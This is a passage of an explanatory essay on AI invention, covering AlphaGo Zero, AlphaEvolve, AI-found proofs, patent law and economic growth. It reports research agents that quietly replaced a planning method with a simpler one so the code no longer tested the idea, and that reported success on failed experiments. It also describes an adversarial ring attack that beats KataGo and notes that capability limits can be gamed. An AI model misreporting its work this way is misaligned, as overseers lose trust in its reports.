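In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves before practising against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In October 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games at all. This is the program Yudkowsky cited against Chollet. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it taught itself:

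1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Its settings are random at first, so it plays at random.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to decide which are worth following. The move it picks this way is usually much better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
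4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search picked, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
5. Each new version plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0. It also used some hand-designed features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

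AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board. About 47 hours into training, it preferred a sequence that professionals often use, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It also learned about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

Learning from human games might even have held AlphaGo Zero back. DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to learn.

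All this depended on a simulator that was exact and very fast. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. At the A-Lab's top speed of 200 samples a day, matching AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games with as many tests would take 67 years. A game of Go inside a computer is also a real game, and the computer can determine the winner with certainty, whereas the A-Lab's software misidentified most of the lab's products.

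"Without human knowledge" is a fair description of how AlphaGo Zero learned strategy, but people still supplied the complete rules, a scoring method that determined who won, and a network suited to a square grid. They also told the program that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. People had invented both Go and the learning method.

### A blind spot in superhuman programs

Learning without human examples can leave surprising gaps. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

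The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

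Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training. A new attacker, with a larger ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat the attackers it had met, but a new one won 81% of games after training with less than 5% as much computing.
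- They built a Go program around a different type of neural network. It lost to ring attacks too.

They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions it would never choose.

Frey cites this weakness, but a program found it, and Pelrine learned the trick from the program. A machine could therefore find weaknesses in another machine's designs, though in Go finding them has not been enough to remove them. An inventor who relied on simulation alone might have a similar problem if a design worked in every situation the simulator generated but failed in one it had not generated.

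### Human text and an automatic score

Most invention problems lack the complete rules and definite winner of a game, but many can still be scored, for example by how fast a program runs. Random changes to a program would rarely raise its score, because most would break it. A language model trained on a lot of human code can suggest changes that at least make sense.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, combines such a model with an automatic score:

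1. A person describes the problem and provides a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs so far and asks Gemini, Google's language model, to improve them.
3. It runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. It keeps the best ones and returns to the second step.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the selection also keeps some variety among the programs. Without that variety, the search could get stuck making small improvements to one approach.

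AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The reduction is only 2%, but it compounds when a computer splits a large matrix into smaller and smaller blocks.

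DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in 20%. Most experiments took only hours to set up.

At Google, AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small example of AI improving itself. By Amdahl's law, the calculation must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

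AlphaEvolve needs far fewer human examples of good solutions than a student would, but it needs people to define exactly what "good" means, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If an evaluator leaves something out, the search can produce a useless program that scores well. Some of the experts' knowledge therefore enters through the score rather than through examples.

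### AlphaEvolve's successors

By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term memory store, a job that had taken people months. Google made the system generally available in July, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Other developers have built similar systems, including the open-source CodeEvolve, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems, according to *CodeEvolve* (2025).

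The machine's contribution is easier to separate from people's in a more recent project on matrices. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω steps, so a smaller exponent ω means a faster method. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best known value of ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

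The researchers started from a technique that people had been refining for 40 years. They reformulated the problem so that a computer could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, and wrote a new program to do it. This produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined their program and produced the rest. The evaluator did not require it to find a new approach to multiplying matrices.

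### Research without a score

In most research, nobody can write an evaluator in advance. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have AI agents take research from an idea to a finished paper with as little human help as possible. They chose machine learning because every experiment could run on a computer. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as proposing ideas, planning experiments and judging results, while Anthropic's Claude models wrote and ran the code.

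The agents generated ideas by combining pairs of existing papers. Trehan and Chopra chose four ideas to pursue after several rounds of AI review and after asking the researchers who wrote the original papers for advice. Three of the four ideas failed.

In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a particular planning method with a model that predicts how an environment will change. Training was slow, and the agent hit a time limit with 1% of the steps complete. It then replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one. The new code was easier to run, but it no longer tested the idea. The plan for another project relied on a fixed dataset, but its method has to gather new data as it learns.

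The agents also overlooked obvious signs of trouble. They went ahead with one comparison even though the existing method was performing 95% below its published level, which made the result meaningless. They reported success when experiments had clearly failed, and used familiar software even when told to use something else.

Trehan and Chopra attribute part of this to missing tacit knowledge, since published papers describe the final set-up but not how the researchers got there. Papers also rarely record failures, so a model trained on every published proof may have had very little training data on why the obvious approach doesn't work.

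The fourth project produced a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to trick a chatbot fails. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to a conference for papers with AI as first author. So the agents could sometimes do the whole job, though people edited the text and stopped most of the failing experiments.

Four projects, each run only once or twice, are too few to estimate a failure rate. The models also date from 2025. The agents described earlier, which studied how weak AI can supervise stronger AI, did much better with a newer model, but they had a score to aim for.

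### Ideas that look new

Coming up with an idea is a separate skill from carrying it out. At Stanford, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language software. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* describes how some of them wrote research ideas and others reviewed those ideas and an AI's without knowing which were which. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* identifies the AI as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown reports in *The Novelty Problem* that reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The experts' ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility.

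In a follow-up, 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and then wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed blind. After this work, scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but a more recent comparison also found a difference. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the earlier work that had probably inspired a published paper and asked for a new idea. The models' ideas clustered around a few patterns, while the human papers were more varied. A single AI idea can therefore seem original even though a thousand AI ideas would be less varied than a thousand human ideas.

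*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether models can find laws they could not look up. An AI agent gets up to 16 rounds of experiments in an invented world, then submits a proposed law for that world. Claude Opus 4.7 found a good enough law in 45% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 64%. Both models could often work out unfamiliar rules from evidence, but they were far from reliable.

### The Unique Games proof

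Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thought in November 2025 that a language model was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant field, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks. The ideas already existed, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

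OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026, went further. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns long lists of constraints, each linking two unknowns so that choosing a value for one leaves only one permitted value for the other. If some solution satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. The conjecture states that when the best solution satisfies only 99% of them, finding one that satisfies even 1% can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It implies that for many practical problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also easy to solve.

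A computer has checked a version of the proof written in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here spreads a choice over many bits, so that reading a few of them can reveal whether the choice is consistent. Specialists had long relied on other codes, including the "long code" and the "short code".

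Moshkovitz also complained that the paper cited a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applied. So the model combined its new code with results that people had already proved, which is how human mathematicians work too.

People were making progress on a related problem at the same time. Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026). Three days later, he and two doctoral students published a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Their proof also used a new code, and Minzer had worked on such problems for seven years, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI's model probably did not get its idea from their paper, because the rumours came before the paper was published.

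The same release contained a method that lowers the matrix multiplication exponent ω to 2.25. Aaronson notes that it takes a completely different approach from the earlier records. The reduction is about 750 times as large as the one Dupont and colleagues achieved in August by refining the old technique. Gowers was on the advisory group that recommended publishing the results.

### Why cheap checks matter

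These successes seem to contradict the failures of Trehan and Chopra's agents. Some of the difference comes from the use of newer models. A large part also comes from how proofs are checked, since a mathematician can tell whether a proof works without building anything, and Lean can check it automatically.

| Case | What people supplied | How to tell whether an attempt worked |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules, the scoring and a learning method | Finish the game on a computer |
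| AlphaEvolve | Human text, a starting program and an evaluator | Run the program and score it |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Human text and about 4,000 problems | Check the proof in Lean, or have a specialist read it |
| Trehan and Chopra's agents | Human text, existing papers and a choice of ideas | Run experiments and judge the results |
| The Stanford ideas | Human text, a topic and related papers | Have a specialist work on each idea for over 100 hours |

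When checking an answer takes little effort, a machine can succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved about 63% of those, or roughly 6% of the original problems. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, which is far less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

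A 6% success rate would be much less useful in the Stanford experiment. At 100 hours of expert work per idea, finding one good idea would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A machine could generate thousands more ideas overnight, but experts wouldn't have time to try them.

Checking the mathematics was also only partly automatic. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after publishing them because of a sign error, and repaired 14 others, according to Huxiu. Lean also cannot determine which problems are worth solving, so people or other AI systems still had to decide that.

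When solutions are easy to check, then, a machine can do without human examples of good ones, at least in a game, and can go well beyond such examples in programming and mathematics. It is much less clear what a machine can do when checking is slow or depends on judgement. AI might learn to predict which ideas will pass a real test, as good researchers do, but it would need to learn from many tested ideas, including failures, which people seldom publish.

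### Does a model that learned from people still depend on them?

OpenAI's model learned its mathematics from human text, so in one sense its proof depends on accumulated human knowledge. Minzer's proof does too, since it uses algebra that other people invented. If learning from earlier people disqualified someone as an inventor, there would be hardly any inventors.

The speed of invention depends more on how soon a machine would run out of new uses for that knowledge and have to wait for people to add to it. That might take a long time. The Erdős result came from connecting existing ideas, and there are far more possible connections between fields than people have tried. But if machines could only combine existing ideas, their inventions would eventually become rarer unless people supplied new ones. The code in the Unique Games proof is evidence that machines can do more, but the evidence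 is weak because only one specialist's first impression supports the claim that the code is new. On closer study, mathematicians may find that it resembles something older.

Developers could test this by giving a model no new human text for several years, letting it choose its own problems, and training each new version on the proofs accepted by the proof checker Lean. If it kept finding important results at the same rate, it would no longer depend on people for new mathematics. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days on its own games, but it never had to choose its own problems.

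A quicker experiment would be to cut off a model's training text at a certain date, as Insilico did with PandaOmics's data, and see which later discoveries the model could make. Developers would have to keep out any later text, because a single modern footnote in an old book could give away the answer. Mathematics would be the easiest subject to start with. A chemist could run the same test, but would need a laboratory to check any proposal people had not already tried.

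## Do people have to understand an invention?

A machine that no longer needed people's knowledge to invent might still have to wait for people to understand its inventions. The clearest test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which computers confirmed within a day but mathematicians still could not explain.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some obvious cases, a function called zeta equals zero only at points on one straight line. His hypothesis matters because those points determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate there can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is only 38,263, but counting primes can't check every case, so mathematicians wanted a proof that would.

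On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and came with no paper to explain it.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Until recently people had to write such proofs by hand. One theorem about stacking spheres took about 20 work-years to formalize in 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

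Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel approves every step. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what people still have to ask about a proof that AI has written:

1. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can read all of it without errors?
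3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a slightly different one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Even a short theorem can be stated incorrectly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a statement, but nobody could prove it. Buzzard also reports that in about one in eight of OpenAI's October results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

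The Riemann proof did well on all four questions. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two programs confirmed it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

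The independent checkers were useful because people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner had just written one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof. That program comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

All this makes an error much less likely than in a long proof that a few specialists have read. But it guarantees only that the theorem is true. It doesn't show which steps contain the main idea, or whether that idea would work on another problem. If there is also a written proof, the Lean code may follow a different argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

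### What mathematicians can explain so far

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put a fluid-flow result with a human-readable proof first, another whose strategy was clear but whose paper still needed work second, and the Riemann proof last. From a very early look, the Riemann proof seemed to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a huge network of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics.

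People worked out the broad structure quickly. An illustrated online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages:

1. Advanced number theory shows that certain weighted sums over the primes can't rise too far above their expected values anywhere in some very long ranges.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push one of these sums over that limit, so there are no zeros there.
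3. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third stages use methods that mathematicians understand well, and the difficulty is in the first. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had the same trouble. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he explains that he used three AI systems to help write a 265-page draft guide, which he posted two days after the release. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, but it derives that inequality from thirteen further assumptions and proves none of them outright.

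Alpöge's own explanation did not help much. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge wrote that a full written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real length was about 60,000. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

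He was right about that. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to finish the first version and 26 days to finish the new one. Shorter code isn't always clearer, though. Sernau also posted an edition meant to be more readable, which is four times as long as the short one.

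Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas. It may take less time if AI can explain the proof as quickly as it shortened it. Mathematicians want an explanation. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Two results from October

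People understood another AI proof much sooner. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps.

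*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time. It lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

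In practice the new methods save almost no time. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by about 1%, and any extra work in each step would cancel that out. The result matters because researchers had used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster. They will now have to re-examine those problems, and the ideas in the proof may help. The invention is valuable mostly for what people, or other AI systems, can learn from it.

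People understood the classification of finite simple groups before AI systems worked on it. The classification lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry much as primes are of whole numbers, and the human proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. In the early 1980s leading mathematicians announced that the proof was finished, but one serious gap remained until others filled it in 2004. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

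Even here, people have not caught up with the machine's work. Somebody has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 groups that belong to no family, to be sure that the formal theorem is the right one. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works.

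### Teaching grandmasters

How long people take to understand a machine's discoveries depends partly on how well the machine's knowledge can be taught. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. The experiment had four steps:

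1. The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from a few example positions and use it in new ones.
3. They dropped concepts that human games already captured well.
4. Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions of the same kind.

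All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its choices, though some improved much more than others. The examples came with no explanation in words. So people can learn at least some ideas that a machine discovered without them.

The study can't show how much they could learn. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The second step had also removed every concept that was hard to teach, and the players were among the best in the world. If only a handful of experts can learn a machine's ideas, those experts could easily fall behind. OpenAI published more than 370 mathematical results in a single day in October. If a mathematician needed a month to understand each one, understanding them all would take about 31 years.

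### Using what nobody can explain

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that a proof nobody can follow is only half a proof. They separate the "logical" notion of proof, which a machine can check, from the "intelligible" one, which gives people ideas they can share and build on. These used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is an answer but not yet a solution. They made a similar argument after Alpöge's release, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

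They admit that the opposite failure, an argument that people find illuminating but that turns out to be wrong, is just as serious. Mathematicians can also do a lot with an answer. Many papers prove theorems by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers, but he could show that it always worked only by assuming the hypothesis. We now know that it does, and a programmer can use it without reading Alpöge's proof. The practical gain is small, because in 2002 other researchers found a fast test that didn't need the assumption.

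Formal results are also easy to reuse. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that once people have added a result to Lean's library, later researchers can use it forever. AI systems can do the same, so they could build a long chain of results before anyone understood the first. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalization in principle, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

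Mathematicians might also lose new methods. A famous problem is useful partly because people invent methods while trying to solve it. In September Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He thought the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, where engineers already know what their models can and can't do. If he is right, most of the benefit of solving the problem would have come from the methods people invented along the way.

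Outside mathematics, it is harder to trust an invention without understanding it. A proof covers every case, but a test of a drug or an engine covers only the cases that somebody tried. The Go program KataGo beat every human opponent until an attacker found a kind of position it had never learned to handle. An explanation of how something works can help people guess where it might fail.

People can use an invention before they understand how it works. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. His discovery then helped chemists design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach, but his explanation was too incomplete to replace long-term testing. One of the new drugs, Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

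AI might also do the repairs and find the further uses. Claude helped cut the Riemann proof to a fraction of its length in five days, and the computer checks made the result safe to accept. A company that asked an AI to fix a drug factory designed by another AI would have no such check. Its engineers would have to understand the repair, test it for a long time or accept it without knowing whether it was sound.

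### What patent law asks for

Mathematicians disagree about who should be named as author of an AI's proof. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI puts its own name on its papers, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to say how much of it they understand.

American patent law requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The Patent Office refused. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court agreed, because the law describes an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court did not decide whether a person can patent something they invented with AI's help.

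In guidance from November 2025, the Patent Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite idea of the complete, working invention. A chemist who asks an AI for a lung drug and gets back a finished molecule may well fail that test, but one who works out how to redesign the molecule so that it survives in the liver has a much better claim to be an inventor.

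The application also has to give what Mokyr calls a recipe, in enough detail for a skilled person in the field to make and use the invention. It doesn't have to explain why the invention works. The US Supreme Court said as early as 1911 that an inventor need not understand the science behind an invention.

A patent does have to give complete instructions for making the invention. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected Amgen's claims to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because the company had given the exact make-up of only 26, and anyone who wanted the rest would have had to find them largely by trial and error. An AI that designed thousands of antibodies could make it easier to describe such a class, though the instructions would still have to work in a laboratory.

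These rules limit who can own an invention, but they don't stop a machine from inventing. A company may use or sell an AI's invention without a patent, or keep it secret. But ownership can affect whether anyone develops it. Few companies would pay for years of clinical trials if a rival could copy the drug straight away. American law protects a new kind of drug from most generic copies for five years, whoever or whatever invented it, but a patent lasts 20 years from the application. A company that wants a patent has good reason to keep a chemist involved, or at least to claim that it did. The Patent Office normally assumes that the inventors named on an application are the right ones.

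### How fast people can decide

People also have to decide what to do with an invention, and many of these decisions take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. They suggest imagining that the past century's technology arrived at its actual pace, but everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have had about a tenth of their usual time to think about each invention.

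Two chemists published a warning in 1974 about chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to limit them. If technology had advanced ten times as fast while governments took just as long, those 13 years would have brought 130 years' worth of new products and uses.

AI might help people decide faster, for example by summarizing the evidence or finding terms that every government could accept. But during those 13 years scientists were also measuring the atmosphere, and they did not report the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until 1985. Companies that made the chemicals also had reasons to resist a ban, and better advice would not remove them.

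Another option is to slow AI down. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

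Their suggested measure is how well a model predicts text, the same measure behind OpenAI's loss record. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people were already worse at this than even a small version of GPT-3. So companies could not set the limit by giving people the same test. They would have to agree on what loss would mean a model was too far ahead of people in abilities that matter.

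Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure is incomplete and easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and instead use reinforcement learning to make it better at research. The model might then invent much more without getting closer to the limit.

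A better measure of ability would still not count how many copies of an AI a company runs. A company could keep each copy at the permitted level and run a million of them, which might produce inventions far faster than people could examine them. To give people enough time to decide, companies would also have to limit the number of copies or how quickly they put the results to use.

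## Would faster invention mean faster economic growth?

Even if people approved machines' inventions as fast as they arrived, the economy might not grow much faster. Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for rising prices. American GDP per person has grown about 2% a year for more than a century, doubling about every 35 years. At 30% a year, which some people expect from AI, it would double in under three years.

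Before an invention affects GDP, a company has to make it work reliably, buy equipment and train staff, and customers have to be willing to pay for it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 has added almost nothing to GDP, because hardly anyone sells anything that depends on it. The drug rentosertib has so far added little beyond what Insilico spends on testing it.

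Even an invention that everyone uses may add less to economic growth than its inventors hoped. A machine that lays bricks ten times faster doesn't get houses built ten times faster if the plumbers and electricians work at their old pace. Frey compared discovery to a chain with weak links, and economists apply the same idea to the whole economy.

### Baumol's cost disease

A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, while a factory worker makes far more goods in an hour. But barbers' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain in their 2017 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, often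 shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends more and more on the work that is hardest to improve.

Suppose an economy has only two tasks, A and B, and needs both. Its output is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/A + 1/B), and both tasks start at 1. This is what happens when only A improves:

| Task A | Task B | Output | Share of spending that goes to A |
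|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |

Unlimited improvement in task A only doubles output, and nearly all of that gain comes early. Doubling productivity in both tasks would also double output. Once A has improved 100-fold, it is so cheap that people spend 99% of their money on B.

In the table, the people who used to do A sit idle. If they all moved to B instead and did it as well as the people already there, B would double and output would reach 4. So the limit depends partly on whether workers can switch to the tasks that machines can't do.

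Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease keeps growth slow. In the example, growth eventually stops, but everyone stays twice as rich, which would be an enormous change.

### When machines do the research

Aghion and colleagues also studied what happens when machines take over research. If research needs every one of its tasks, the result depends on how far automation goes:

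- If machines take over some research tasks and then no more, technology gets a boost, but its growth rate eventually returns to what it was.
- If machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a higher but steady rate.
- If machines take over all the tasks, new ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines to find more ideas. In their equations, income then becomes infinite by a certain date, provided that each idea makes the next one easier to find.

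They also show that growth can explode when machines do only half the tasks in research and half in production. But this requires tasks to substitute for one another much more easily, so that a laboratory short of experiments could make up for the shortage with more analysis.

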